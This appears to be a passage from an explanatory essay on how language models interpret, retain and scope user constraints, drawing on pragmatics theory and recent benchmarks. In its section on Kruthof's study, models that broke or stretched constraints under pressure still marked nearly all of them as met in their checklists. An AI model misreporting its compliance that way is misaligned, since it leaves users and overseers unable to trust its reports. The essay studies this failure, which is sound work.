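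When a user raises a barred subject, the model can use accommodation to judge whether the user has lifted the constraint, by checking whether the remark makes sense with the constraint still in force. "I bet it was the sister" does, so the constraint still applies and the model should neither confirm nor deny the guess. "How does it end?" makes little sense unless the model is allowed to answer. "Why did the sister do it?" is harder to judge because it takes her guilt for granted. Under Lewis's rule, such an assumption joins the shared background if nobody objects. But the reader may have skipped ahead or may be testing a guess, and the model can't use accommodation to tell which. If the reader is guessing, explaining the motive would unintentionally confirm the guess.

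Lewis applies the rule for permissibility only to what the master says to the slave. If the model accidentally reveals that the sister is guilty and the reader doesn't complain, her guilt becomes common knowledge, but the reader hasn't agreed to hear anything else. A sentence in a web page or file that an agent opens can't lift the developer's ban either.

A change of topic is weaker evidence of a lapse. If the reader asks for a soup recipe and then returns to the novel, the recipe was acceptable with the constraint in place, so nothing in the detour lifted it. Lewis notes that a phrase such as "in view of what is known" can govern later sentences "until further notice", and the same default suits most constraints within a conversation. The exceptions are constraints that fitted only the old topic. "Keep it simple", said about a tax form, may not be meant for a question about the user's own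 profession. (Whether a preference should follow the user into other tasks or sessions is a separate difficulty.)

Whether a constraint still applies after the task is finished depends mostly on its purpose. A reader who asked for no spoilers and then writes "finished it last night!" no longer needs spoilers for that novel withheld. A developer who asked for the config to be left alone during a bug fix may not mind changes to it after accepting the fix, but if the reason was that an auditor had approved the file, the constraint still applies.

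Lewis also observed that some parts of the conversational score move more easily in one direction than the other. Standards of precision rise more easily than they fall, and raising them can seem commendable even when it gets in the way of the conversation. A user who said "keep it simple" may later ask a question that calls for one exact answer. The model could easily keep answering with that precision afterwards, and the user might be slow to object, even though they wanted it only once.

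*When Instructions Change* (Yang, 2026) turns distinctions like these into labels for training models. Each instruction has a status, such as active, replaced, revoked or expired, which changes in response to what the user says. The examples below show the main changes for the novel.

| What the reader says | What happens to "no spoilers" | Later replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Spoilers are fine now." | The reader revokes it | It stays off |
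| "Just this once, tell me who dies." | The reader makes an exception | It applies in full again |
| "Only hide the ending." | A narrower constraint replaces it | Only the ending is off limits |
| "No spoilers until I've finished." | It gets an end date | It expires when the reader finishes |
| "No spoilers when my son is reading along." | It becomes conditional | It sleeps until the son joins |
| "Remember, no spoilers." | Nothing | It applies as before |

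Yang warns that exceptions and revocations are easy to confuse. "OK, you can raise the timeout" could be either, and the difference appears only when the agent is about to raise it again the next day. A model that loses track of whether a constraint still holds can under-apply it by breaking it while it is in force, which Yang calls omission, or over-apply it by following it after it has lapsed, which Yang calls residue.

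### How well models keep to an earlier constraint

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) is the longest of the recent tests. It takes constraints from real conversations with chatbots, such as "Don't use any pronouns" and "Include rhymes", and places them in 1,400 simulated conversations of 50 turns each. In every turn, an invented person asks an everyday question, and another language model judges whether the reply meets every constraint then in force. The test covered ten models that anyone can download and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which did best overall. The table shows how many percentage points the share of replies meeting every constraint fell between the first turn and the last.

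| Model | One constraint throughout | Three from the start | One at first, rising to three | Added and replaced at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 10.5 | 24.4 | 40.0 | 9.0 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 4.5 | 16.5 | 40.5 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.0 | 33.0 | 50.0 | 13.0 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 35.5 | 41.5 | 59.5 | 41.0 |
| Gemma3-4B | 54.5 | 62.0 | 93.5 | 48.0 |
| Average of all eleven | 26.1 | 37.5 | 65.4 | 27.2 |

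The third column exaggerates the effect of time, because the model must meet three constraints in the last turn and only one in the first. The first column is a fairer measure of retention. Even there, the share of replies in which the average model followed a single, unchanging instruction fell by about 25 percentage points.

When the user told a model to forget the old constraint and gave it a new one, compliance returned to about its first-turn level and then fell again, often faster than before. The length of the conversation therefore can't be the whole explanation. The loss of old text can't explain every fall either. Some models ran out of room for the full history, but compliance also fell in the random condition, where the constraints in force were never more than 15 turns back.

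Yang reports that training can remove most of the decline. Three sizes of Qwen3, a family of downloadable models, lost between 15.9 and 32.5 points over the first 30 turns of the three-constraint conversations. After Yang trained them to list the current status of every instruction before answering, they lost between 2.5 and 3.0 points. But the three constraints stay the same throughout those conversations, so the results don't show whether the models had learned to recognise when a constraint no longer applies.

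In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) tested whether models break constraints because they have forgotten them. Seven models each wrote proposals for 38 research briefs, which contained five to eight firm constraints, such as limits on resources. The user then pressed for improvements over six turns, with requests like "Make it more novel" and "Add one more component". After most turns, Kruthof asked the model to restate the constraints in a separate copy of the conversation. The restatements were 97.3% accurate, yet many final proposals no longer fully respected constraints that the model could restate.

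The share of such proposals depended on the model and the judge. With Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, it ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. With GPT-5.4 as judge, it ranged from 42.1% to 98.7%. Kruthof also used the Opus judge to track two models turn by turn. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite fell short of full compliance in 42.1% of runs at the first turn, 78.9% at the second and 86.8% at the fifth, so most of the increase came with the first request for improvement. GPT-5.4's rate never exceeded 21.1%.

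Ordinary forgetting can't explain these results. The brief was still in the conversation, which filled at most 6.3% of the space available, and the models could repeat it. If they had forgotten it, reminders should also have fixed the problem. When Kruthof made the models review the brief twice during the conversation, the share fell from 55.4% to 36.0% for Qwen3-235B but only from 93.4% to 92.1% for Llama.

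Kruthof's results suggest that the models still considered the constraints in force when they stretched or broke them. The prompts required the final proposals to include a checklist of constraints. Of 229 listed constraints that the proposal had stretched or broken, the models marked 223 as met and flagged none. A model that thought a constraint had lapsed would more naturally have dropped it or said so, and in only 2 of 282 cases did a model openly renegotiate one. In *SEQUOR*, the instructions come with phrases like "In every reply" or "For the duration of this chat", so a model that judged they no longer applied would have been mistaken. Canaverde and colleagues scored only the replies, so their results can't show whether a model made that mistake or just failed to act on the instruction.

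Some of the 223 may be disagreements about scope. Under the Opus judge, about nine in ten of the faulty proposals had stretched a constraint rather than clearly violated it, and a model that read the limit generously could honestly tick the box. This doesn't explain all of them, because human raters found outright violations in 36.6% of the proposals written under pressure and in 7.7% of those written in a single turn. Kruthof leaves open whether the models were giving too much weight to the latest request or trying to impress. In Lewis's terms, "Add one more component" lifts a budget limit only if no further component would fit within it. Even then, a cooperative assistant would say that the limit had to change.

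We can learn little from these tests about a ban like "no spoilers". Canaverde and colleagues left out constraints on content, partly because they were hard to extract from real conversations. Yang's training data does include lapsed instructions, but Yang could not score the ones that only forbid something, which made up 37.8% of the total. Once a reader has lifted "no spoilers", a reply without spoilers could mean that the model is still obeying the old constraint or that it had nothing to reveal.

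## Weighing possible scopes and the value of asking

A model that can't tell exactly what a constraint covers can still estimate how likely each scope is and how bad each mistake would be. When a reader halfway through a detective novel says "don't tell me the ending", Grice's maxim of quantity suggests that events before the ending are fine to reveal. But some readers who say this don't want to hear about anything past their page and have worded the request loosely. The rational speech acts model assigns a probability to each possibility, which the listener can use to decide whether to answer, hold something back or ask.

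### A listener who reasons about a speaker

Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, introduced the model for games in which a listener guesses which object a word refers to. Goodman and Frank (2016), in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, illustrate it with three faces. One has a hat and glasses, one has only glasses, and one has neither. A speaker who can mention either a hat or glasses says "my friend has glasses", and people tend to pick the face with only glasses. If the friend had both, the speaker would have done better to mention the hat.

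The model breaks this reasoning into steps. A literal listener takes the words at face value, and a speaker chooses words by considering what the literal listener would make of them. A pragmatic listener then works back from the words to what such a speaker probably meant. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, give a formula for each step. Applied to constraints, with *s* for a possible scope and *u* for the user's words, the formulas are:

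literal listener: L₀(s | u) ∝ P(s) × fits(u, s)

speaker: S(u | s) ∝ exp(α × [log L₀(s | u) − cost(u)])

pragmatic listener: L₁(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S(u | s)

The sign ∝ means the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. P(s) is the prior, the probability of a scope before the user has said anything about it. The term fits(u, s) is 1 if the words are true of the scope and 0 if they aren't. A command counts as true of a scope if a user who wanted that scope would want the command carried out. The cost term measures how hard a phrase is to produce, and α, the speaker's rationality, controls how reliably they pick the most useful phrase.

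Scontras and colleagues show that, if the literal listener has no expectations, the speaker's formula reduces to truth, informativeness and economy, which correspond to Grice's maxims of quality, quantity and manner.

### Three scopes for one request

Suppose the reader might want to protect only the ending, all events past the page they've reached, or anything about the story. Before the reader speaks, the model gives these scopes probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The reader can say "don't tell me the ending", "no spoilers" or "tell me nothing". The first is true of all three scopes, the second of the two wider ones, and the third only of the widest.

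The literal listener rules out the scopes that don't fit the words and rescales the rest.

| What the reader says | Ending only | All later events | Anything about the story |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Don't tell me the ending" | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| "No spoilers" | 0 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| "Tell me nothing" | 0 | 0 | 1 |

"Don't tell me the ending" rules nothing out, so it leaves the priors unchanged. With a rationality of 1 and no costs, the speaker chooses each phrase in proportion to the probability that phrase gives the intended scope. Rescaling each column of the table above to sum to 1 gives the speaker's probabilities.

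| What the reader wants to protect | "Don't tell me the ending" | "No spoilers" | "Tell me nothing" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ending only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All later events | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0 |
| Anything about the story | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.80 |

The pragmatic listener multiplies each scope's prior by the chance that a reader with that scope in mind would have said "don't tell me the ending". This gives 0.3 × 1 = 0.300 for the ending only, 0.6 × 0.41 = 0.247 for all later events, and 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.008 for anything about the story. Dividing by their sum, 0.555, gives probabilities of about 0.54, 0.45 and 0.01. The same calculation for "no spoilers" gives about 0.97 for all later events and 0.03 for anything about the story.

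The quantity inference raises the probability of the narrow scope from 0.30 to 0.54. That makes it the most likely scope, but leaves a 0.46 chance that the reader meant a wider one. A model that treated the narrow scope as certain would tell many of these readers about chapter 15 against their wishes.

Goodman and Frank let the literal listener use the priors, as this example does. Scontras and colleagues usually assume a literal listener who considers every scope equally likely. That assumption changes the results little here. The three scopes get probabilities of 0.54, 0.43 and 0.03 for "don't tell me the ending", and the scope covering all later events gets 0.93 for "no spoilers".

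The rationality setting matters much more. Raising it from 1 to 4 increases the probability that the constraint covers only the ending from 0.54 to 0.72, and raising it to 8 increases that probability to 0.90. Scontras and colleagues report that most models use values between 0 and 20, and that the value generally has no direct theoretical meaning. Researchers usually choose it by fitting the model to people's answers, which a language model can't do while talking to a new user.

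Some evidence suggests that listeners adjust for how carefully a speaker chooses words. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) describes an experiment by Grodner and Sedivy, who tracked people's eyes as they followed instructions such as "pick up the tall cup". Listeners normally take "tall" to imply a contrast with a short cup, so they look at the tall cup sooner when a short one is present. They showed no sign of this when they had been told that the speaker had an impairment affecting language and the speaker also misnamed objects and gave redundant descriptions. *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation* reports a related effect with children and adults as speakers. By the same reasoning, a model should infer less from the exact wording of a hurried "dont tell me ending" than from that of a carefully drafted list of rules.

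### Why "who did it" still covers the whole solution

The maxim of quantity alone would imply that "don't tell me who did it" allows revealing the method and the motive. The rational speech acts model includes the same inference, but a strong prior can outweigh it.

Suppose only 5% of readers who are avoiding a solution would accept hearing how and why, and the alternative phrase is "don't tell me the solution". The pragmatic listener then raises the probability of the narrow scope from 0.05 to about 0.10, which leaves a probability of about 0.90 that the whole solution is off limits. Scontras and colleagues point out that a listener can draw such an inference and still think its conclusion is probably false.

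The topic of conversation also affects the prior probability of the narrow scope. If the model has just offered a choice between who, how and why, that prior might be 0.5, and the same calculation then gives 0.75. Differences in priors can therefore explain why similar sentences have different scopes without Horn's and Levinson's opposing principles, but the explanation depends on how accurate the priors are.

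Grice's maxims also imply that the agent can infer less from an omission when the longer instruction would have taken more effort to give. Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 0.3 that "don't touch the config" bans only edits to the file, and 0.7 that it also bans code that overrides the file. If the speaker's formula has no penalty for the longer instruction, the developer's failure to mention overriding raises the probability of the narrow scope to 0.51. With a penalty of 3, the probability rises only to 0.31.

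### Where the priors come from

Frank and Goodman measured priors by telling people that someone had used an unknown word for one of the objects on the screen and asking them to bet on which one. These bets alone correlated only weakly (0.19) with how other people responded to a real word such as "blue". When the bets were combined with the formula for how informative the word was, the correlation rose to 0.99, or 0.87 without the cases where the model predicted 0 or 100.

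Researchers could do something similar for constraints by telling participants that a reader halfway through a detective novel has stated a limit in a language the participants don't know, then asking what the limit probably is. The answers would differ for a textbook or a film the user has already seen, so each kind of request would need its own measurement. When measuring isn't practical, Scontras and colleagues recommend checking whether the prediction holds under several different priors. If the prior were 0.1 for the ending only and 0.8 for all later events, the ending-only reading of "don't tell me the ending" would have a probability of about 0.21, so the conclusion in this example doesn't hold under that prior.

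Priors may also explain more of how people interpret words than the early results suggested. Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021), in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, compared the full model with a literal listener model that used only word meanings and priors. Over three experiments, the full model fitted people's answers well, but no better than the literal listener did. People showed only modest signs of reasoning about the speaker, and only in very limited circumstances.

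If people treat constraints the same way, someone told "don't tell me the ending" would keep the probability of the narrow scope at 0.30 and think that the reader probably wants all later events kept back. The listeners in these games made single guesses about objects on a web page, so the results may understate what people do in a real conversation. Sikos and colleagues also found that the speakers did choose informative words, so a model that takes word choice into account could interpret a speaker better than the human listeners did.

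### Where the alternatives come from

The worked example allowed the reader only three phrases. Suppose we add a fourth, "only the ending is off limits", which is true only of the narrowest scope. If the new phrase carries no penalty for the effort of saying it, a reader who wants to protect just the ending will usually choose it, so "don't tell me the ending" becomes evidence that the reader wants more than the ending protected. The probability that the constraint covers just the ending falls from 0.54 to 0.21. Giving the new phrase an effort penalty of 3 raises that probability to 0.50. A model can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same words, depending on which alternatives it considers and how easy it thinks they are to say.

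Scontras and colleagues say that researchers have no agreed method for choosing alternatives, the things a speaker might have said. Many experiments avoid the problem by giving speakers a fixed list of words, which chatbot users don't have. Researchers have started using language models to write the alternatives. *(RSA)²* (2025) has a model write 50 for each situation and uses the probability the model assigns to each one to estimate how likely people are to say it.

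It isn't clear how many alternatives are enough. In *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025), speakers built from language models communicated better when they considered 32 alternatives than when they considered 10. In *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (2026), Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke varied the number in a task where a speaker has to pick out one item from several, and found no significant difference.

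Tsvilodub and colleagues split the reasoning into parts. They used language models to propose alternative phrases or interpretations and to judge them, and ordinary program code for the rest. The models were good at proposing, and people rated their interpretations about as natural as ones the researchers had written. They judged less reliably, especially on theoretical questions, such as whether a description is literally true of an object or whether a reply breaks one of Grice's maxims. GPT-3.5-turbo marked almost every maxim as broken, while people were more reluctant to do so.

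This is a concern for constraints because deciding which scopes a phrase fits is the same kind of judgment. But these tests used GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and a small version of Llama 3.1, all far behind current models. Splitting up the task mostly improved accuracy for the two weaker models, not for GPT-4o, so a stronger model may already do much of this reasoning without the extra structure.

For each scope under consideration, the speaker's formula also needs other ways the user could have expressed that scope. *Surprisal Minimisation over Goal-directed Alternatives Predicts Production Choice in Dialogue* (Utting, Giulianelli and Sinclair, 2026) distinguishes other ways to express the same message from other things the speaker could plausibly have said at that point. After "My boss confirmed", a speaker who means "that we were absolutely crazy" could instead have said "we were wildly off the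 mark". "That the meeting has been rescheduled" would fit the sentence just as well but express something else. A model that only listed plausible next messages might come up with "thanks" and "who wrote it?", which wouldn't help it work out what the reader wants to protect.

One analysis of conversations found that a preference for the most predictable way of expressing a message best explained speakers' choices of wording. Length was a weaker and less consistent guide. This finding could help a model interpret "Don't tell me who did it". "Don't tell me the solution" is just as short, but if readers of mysteries say it less often, the model should infer less from the user not having said it.

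Park, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PragReST*, trained models to make these comparisons themselves. Each model wrote its own practice questions, then practised contrasting a speaker's words with what the speaker could have said instead to explain what the speaker meant. The accuracy of the model Qwen3-14B rose by an average of 5.5 percentage points on three tests of implied meaning, to about the level of the available human scores. But a version trained in the same way without the comparisons gained 3.0 points, so the comparisons account for somewhat less than half of the improvement.

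In one of the tests, Park and colleagues also sorted the errors by type. Cases where the model missed what the speaker was trying to convey fell from 40 to 22, and overly literal answers fell from 30 to 15, but conclusions unsupported by the context did not become less common. A model with this training might be better at recognizing that "no spoilers" includes hints, but still just as likely to infer a permission the user never meant to give.

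### How well people complete a message

Priors are most useful when speaker and listener share them, as *PleaSQLarify* (2026) argues for database queries. With enough common ground, even a vague request can leave one interpretation far more probable than the rest. When no interpretation stands out, the two can resolve the ambiguity with further questions.

Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, measured how well people fill such gaps when a machine is speaking. Their 114 participants watched 24 changing numbers from four drones and had to click on any that became critical. Before each scene, a briefing told them about some of the problems to come. One group's assistant named every problem in full ("drone 3, battery low") until it ran out of speaking time. The other group's assistant took the briefing into account and said only "battery low" when it predicted that the participant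 would know which drone it meant.

After these shortened alerts, the participant's first click was right 92.7% of the time (793 of 855), compared with 29.0% for someone relying on the wording alone. By the end of the scene, participants had found a problem that the alert referred to in 95.3% of cases, compared with 97.9% for alerts that named the drone. Their first correct click came about half a second sooner with the shortened alerts, because those took less time to say. The group with this assistant caught 85.8% of all critical problems, compared with 78.5% in the other group. But its assistant also chose different problems to mention, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the shorter wording.

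The result shows that a listener with the right background can recover most of what a short message leaves out. It is weaker evidence that the listener will find everything the message covers, because participants were marked correct if they clicked on any one of the problems the alert could refer to. When an alert covered two current problems, participants caught both 70% of the time. A model may similarly recognize that "no spoilers" covers the murderer's name but miss that it also covers the title of the sequel.

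Das and colleagues also point out that their assistant's estimate of what people knew was accurate by design, because it came from the briefing. A reader who types "no spoilers" has no estimate that reliable of what the model knows or will assume, and may leave out something the model can't fill in.

### When a question is worth asking

When the priors and the wording leave real doubt, the model could ask. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) propose that people decide whether to ask by considering how much they could lose by acting now. In their example, a customer asks a bartender, "What drinks do you have?" The customer may want a cocktail or a soft drink, so the bartender can list one kind, list everything, or ask which the customer wants.

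The regret of a response is the difference between its value and that of the best response the bartender could have given with full knowledge of what the customer wanted. The expected regret averages this over the customer's possible goals, *g*, for the response that looks best at the moment, *r\**:

expected regret = Σ P(g) × [best value for g − value of r\* for g]

Decision theorists call this quantity the expected value of perfect information. It is an upper limit on what a question can be worth, because real answers may be vague and leave some doubt.

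In the model, people become more likely to ask as expected regret rises:

probability of asking = 1 / (1 + exp(−τ × (expected regret − c)))

Here *c* is the level of expected regret at which asking and acting are equally likely, and τ determines how sharply behaviour changes around that level. Listing the right kind of drink scores 1, listing the wrong kind scores 0, and listing everything scores 1 minus a penalty for the longer answer.

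Tsvilodub and colleagues tested this with 125 participants, who chose the bartender's reply in this and similar scenes. The bar had either four or eight drinks. The customer was either equally likely to want each kind or almost certain to want one particular kind. With eight drinks, participants asked more often when the customer's wishes were uncertain. With four drinks, uncertainty made no credible difference to how often they asked, but it made them more likely to list every drink.

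The researchers then fitted the model to these choices. Putting the average fitted values into the formulas gives the following predictions.

| Situation | Best reply without asking | Expected regret | Probability of asking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eight drinks, wishes uncertain | List all eight | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Eight drinks, wishes fairly clear | List the likely kind | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| Four drinks, wishes uncertain | List all four | 0.11 | 0.44 |
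| Four drinks, wishes fairly clear | List all four | 0.11 | 0.44 |

Listing four drinks takes so little effort that the customer's wishes hardly matter. The full model predicted participants' choices better than versions that left out either the uncertainty or the effort of a long answer. But it did not predict their tendency to choose whichever kind of drink the story had mentioned last.

The formula describes what people did, but it would make a poor rule for a chatbot. With the fitted values, it predicts that people will ask a question about a third of the time even when expected regret is zero. This prediction goes beyond the data, since every bar scene left some doubt. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a question has no informational value if the answer wouldn't change the agent's beliefs, its permissions, or how good its options are.

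### More doubt did not mean more questions

The second experiment in *Act or Clarify?* had 120 participants and used instructions, which are closer to constraints. In one scene, a friend says "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. Participants rated how likely they were to open a cabinet, ask which one holds the pots, ask why they should do it, say "OK" without acting, or do nothing. Other scenes left unclear how or by when to carry out the instruction. Some possible mistakes were minor, such as opening the wrong cabinet, and others were serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer.

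A little doubt, compared with none, raised the rating for asking by about 20 points on a 100-point scale. More doubt did not raise it further, but people's willingness to act directly fell with each increase in doubt. When mistakes had serious consequences, the rating for asking rose by about 4 points and the rating for acting fell by about 7.

Tsvilodub and colleagues take this as evidence that people decide in two stages, first considering whether they know enough to act and only then comparing the possible actions. Any real doubt may be enough to make people think of asking. That fits the researchers' formula only if people facing two cabinets are already well past the point where they start to ask. If the right cabinet is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, the values fitted to the bar scenes would predict that the probability of asking rises from about 0.76 with two cabinets to 0.85 with three.

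They did not fit the model to this experiment, partly because they had no common scale for how bad a tedious answer and a broken door are. Comparing a spoiler with an overlong reply is similarly hard, since a reader can skim the reply but can't forget the murderer's name. In their experiments, they also didn't vary the drawbacks of asking, such as delay or the risk of looking incompetent.

### Guarded answers

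The reader who said "don't tell me the ending" knows from the cover that there is a second murder halfway through the book. They ask, "Is the second murder as shocking as people say?" Someone who still wants the ending kept from them could ask this, so the question doesn't lift the constraint. A full answer would explain that the victim is the character everyone suspected, while a guarded answer would say only that most readers find the murder shocking and that it changes the investigation.

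Suppose the full answer is worth 1 if the reader wants only the ending kept secret, and −4 if the reader wants more than that kept secret. The guarded answer is worth 0.4 in both cases, since it is safe but less satisfying, and a refusal is worth 0. The probabilities come from the worked example above.

| Reply | Only the ending is off limits (0.54) | More is off limits (0.46) | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
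| Full answer | 1 | −4 | −1.30 |
| Guarded answer | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The guarded answer is the best choice without asking. If only the ending is off limits, it falls 0.6 short of the full answer; otherwise, no option would have been better. Its expected regret is therefore 0.54 × 0.6, or about 0.32. If the model could come up with only a full answer or a refusal, it would have to refuse, and the expected regret would be 0.54 × 1 = 0.54.

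A good guarded answer therefore lowers the value of asking. If the delay and annoyance of a question reduce the value to the reader by 0.4, the question is worth asking when the only alternative is a refusal, but not when the model can give the guarded answer. A better guarded answer, with a value of 0.7, would reduce the expected regret to 0.16. A bartender who can list every drink also has less reason to ask, though the safe reply to an open question includes more information, while the safe reply under a ban includes less.

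When a guarded answer is available, the size of the possible loss doesn't matter. If the loss from the spoiler were 1 instead of 4, the expected regret of the guarded answer would still be 0.32, because the model would not give the full answer in either case. Without a guarded answer, the expected regret would be 0.46 for the smaller loss and 0.54 for the larger one. This may be why people in the second experiment, where no reply could complete the task safely, were somewhat more inclined to ask when a mistake would cause a larger loss.

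Greater confidence can even make asking more valuable. With these numbers, the full answer becomes the best choice once the model is more than 88% sure that only the ending is off limits. At a rationality of 8, the model is 90% sure, so it would give the full answer. Its expected regret would then be 0.43, higher than before, because the full answer carries a one in ten chance of a serious spoiler. Asking is most useful near the point where the model would switch from one reply to the other, which here is well above 50%.

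If the reader had said "no spoilers", a question would achieve nothing. The model might not know whether the constraint covers all later events or anything about the story, but it would withhold the victim's name in either case. (The widest scope might rule out even the guarded answer. It has a probability of only 0.03 after "no spoilers" and 0.01 after "don't tell me the ending", so treating the guarded answer as safe makes little difference.)

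*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) distinguishes an option that is best whatever the person's unstated preferences are from a compromise that only limits the greatest possible regret. If a reader says "no spoilers", a guarded answer is close to best whatever they meant. If they say "don't tell me the ending", the guarded answer is a compromise that may apply the constraint slightly too broadly, since a reader who was happy to hear about the murder gets less than they wanted. A model that overestimates how satisfying its guarded answers are will also ask too rarely, because it uses their assumed value to calculate expected regret.

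The reader can easily correct the compromise if the model also offers to say who dies. This offer is safe because the reader already knows about the murder. If they didn't, asking "Do you mind hearing who dies in chapter 14?" would itself be a spoiler, and the model would have to weigh that when deciding whether to ask.

A task can be impossible under the user's constraint even when the agent knows exactly what the constraint covers. For example, the developer's bug might be fixable only by changing a config file that the constraint clearly covers. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* treats this as a separate case, in which the user has to loosen a requirement. The useful question is then whether the agent may change that file.

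## Where language models draw the boundary wrongly

The calculations above assume that a model can estimate what a user probably meant. Researchers have mostly tested this ability with short dialogues in which the model has to identify what a speaker implied. Models now do well on the older tests, but they still apply constraints too broadly or too narrowly when they have to write a reply or carry out a task.

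### Tests of implied meaning

Esther asks Juan if he can come to her party on Friday, and he replies, "I have to work." Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, tested whether models could tell if replies like this meant yes or no. On 600 such exchanges, people were right 86.2% of the time. Models that had only learned to continue text scored between 51% and 61% without worked examples, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4 scored about 82%, and it matched people when the researchers had it reason step by step.

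In *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*, Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2022) used multiple-choice questions on seven tasks, including irony, metaphor and hinted requests. In one question, a woman points at a full bag of rubbish and asks her husband, "Are you going out?" The options include that she wants him to take the rubbish out and the literal reading, that she wants to know his plans. When the best models of the time made a mistake, they tended to choose the literal reading. A model with the same tendency would take "no spoilers" to ban outright revelations but allow hints.

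Small models now match people on both tests. Qwen3-14B scored 82.7% on the yes-or-no test and 81.7% on the multiple-choice test. After extra training by Park and colleagues, it scored 86.5% and 85.8%, compared with 86.2% and 86.4% for people. The tests are therefore of little use for comparing good models.

*DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) made the task harder by keeping a question's words the same and changing the situation. "Don't you feel cold?" is a request to close the window when a timid guest says it to a host beside an open, draughty window, but in another scene it could be an offer to turn on the heater. The model is given one scene and chooses from five readings. Each of the four wrong readings would suit the question in some other situation. On the 400 hardest items, the twelve models scored between 45% (GPT-5-Nano) and 67% (OpenAI's o3), while people averaged 88%.

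Part of that gap comes from how Arai and Ren chose the items. An item could count as hard because people and models disagreed about it, and the right answer was whatever at least four out of five people had picked. The kind of mistake is more informative than the score. In one scene, an older sibling asks a younger one who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as a kind offer, but a model chose the reading "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." Models often picked a stronger reading than the scene supported, which is the opposite of the literal mistakes in the older test. A model that treated "no spoilers" this way might interpret it as a ban on discussing the story at all.

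### Choosing the right reading and acting on it

A model can pick the right paraphrase of a constraint and still break the constraint in its reply. The options in a multiple-choice test reveal a distinction that the model would have to notice unaided in a conversation. The right paraphrase of "no spoilers", perhaps "the reader doesn't want to learn later events", also doesn't settle whether to mention the sequel's title. A recap involves dozens of small choices, any of which could give something away, whereas a test question calls for only one. A model may also have a reason to act against a constraint it interprets correctly. In the loophole tests, Llama-3.1-70B correctly interpreted what "some" suggests but usually handed over a single ring. Hu and colleagues warned against expecting models that did well on their test to behave "pragmatically" in applications.

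*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests whether models recognize when a user's stored preference should decide the answer to a request. Each preference and request appears in two versions with different circumstances. For example, a coffee drinker who insists on single-origin beans and a hand-poured cup asks what to get at a market stall. In one version the user's wristband holds plenty of credit, and in the other it holds only enough for the self-serve urn. The user has the same preference in both versions, but it should decide the answer only in the first. There are 1,227 such pairs, and the model has to infer from the circumstances whether to follow the preference.

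Eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, first chose from four ready-made replies for each situation in a pair. They chose suitably in both situations in 23.6% to 66.4% of pairs, depending on the model. When they wrote their own replies, both were suitable in only 3.6% to 18.3% of pairs. The models usually applied the preference too broadly, relying on it in both situations in 71% to 92% of pairs.

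Claude Opus 5 made this mistake with the coffee. When given the four replies, it picked the cheap house drip for the user who was short of credit, but when it wrote its own, it told the same user to "Skip the urn" and buy coffee later at another shop.

Lu and colleagues caution that the success rates for choosing and for writing aren't directly comparable. Another language model graded the written replies, and it counted even implicit reliance on a preference as following it. The researchers also dropped pairs in which a reply covered both possibilities, such as by recommending one thing if the user is alone and another in company. But even in the pairs where a model had chosen the right reply both times, the same models relied on the preference in both situations 72% to 92% of the time when writing. They had already matched the right reply to each situation, so the difficulty of the situations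 can't be the main reason they failed when writing.

### Feedback that spreads to other tasks

Models can over-apply a constraint even when the user has stated its scope. "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss" still allows emojis in a birthday message to a friend. In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) found that putting instructions like this in a model's prompt also changed its replies to requests the instructions didn't cover. They developed a training method called C3PO to limit this effect.

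C3PO starts from one sentence of feedback and collects three kinds of practice prompts. In one example, the user wants specific Python coding questions answered with only a code snippet.

| Kind of prompt | Example | What the model should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In-scope | "Write a basic Queue class in Python." | Give only the code |
| Near-scope | "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?" | Answer as it did before |
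| Out-of-scope | "When did the Haitian revolution begin?" | Answer as it did before |

GPT-4 writes the in-scope and near-scope prompts, and the out-of-scope prompts come from an existing collection. The near-scope prompts are important because a model could learn to answer history questions as usual but still drop its explanations whenever a prompt contained the word "Python".

For each in-scope prompt *x*, the model writes an ordinary reply, *y⁻*, and then revises it to follow the feedback, which gives *y⁺*. For the other prompts, C3PO keeps the model's ordinary reply, *y*. Training then tries to reduce a single number, the loss, which has three parts:

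loss = L_DPO(in-scope) + λ₁ × L_SFT(out-of-scope) + λ₂ × L_SFT(near-scope)

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly training protects the old behaviour. Writing π₀ for the model before training and π for the model as it changes, the two kinds of loss for a single prompt are:

L_DPO = −log σ( log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

L_SFT = −log π(y|x)

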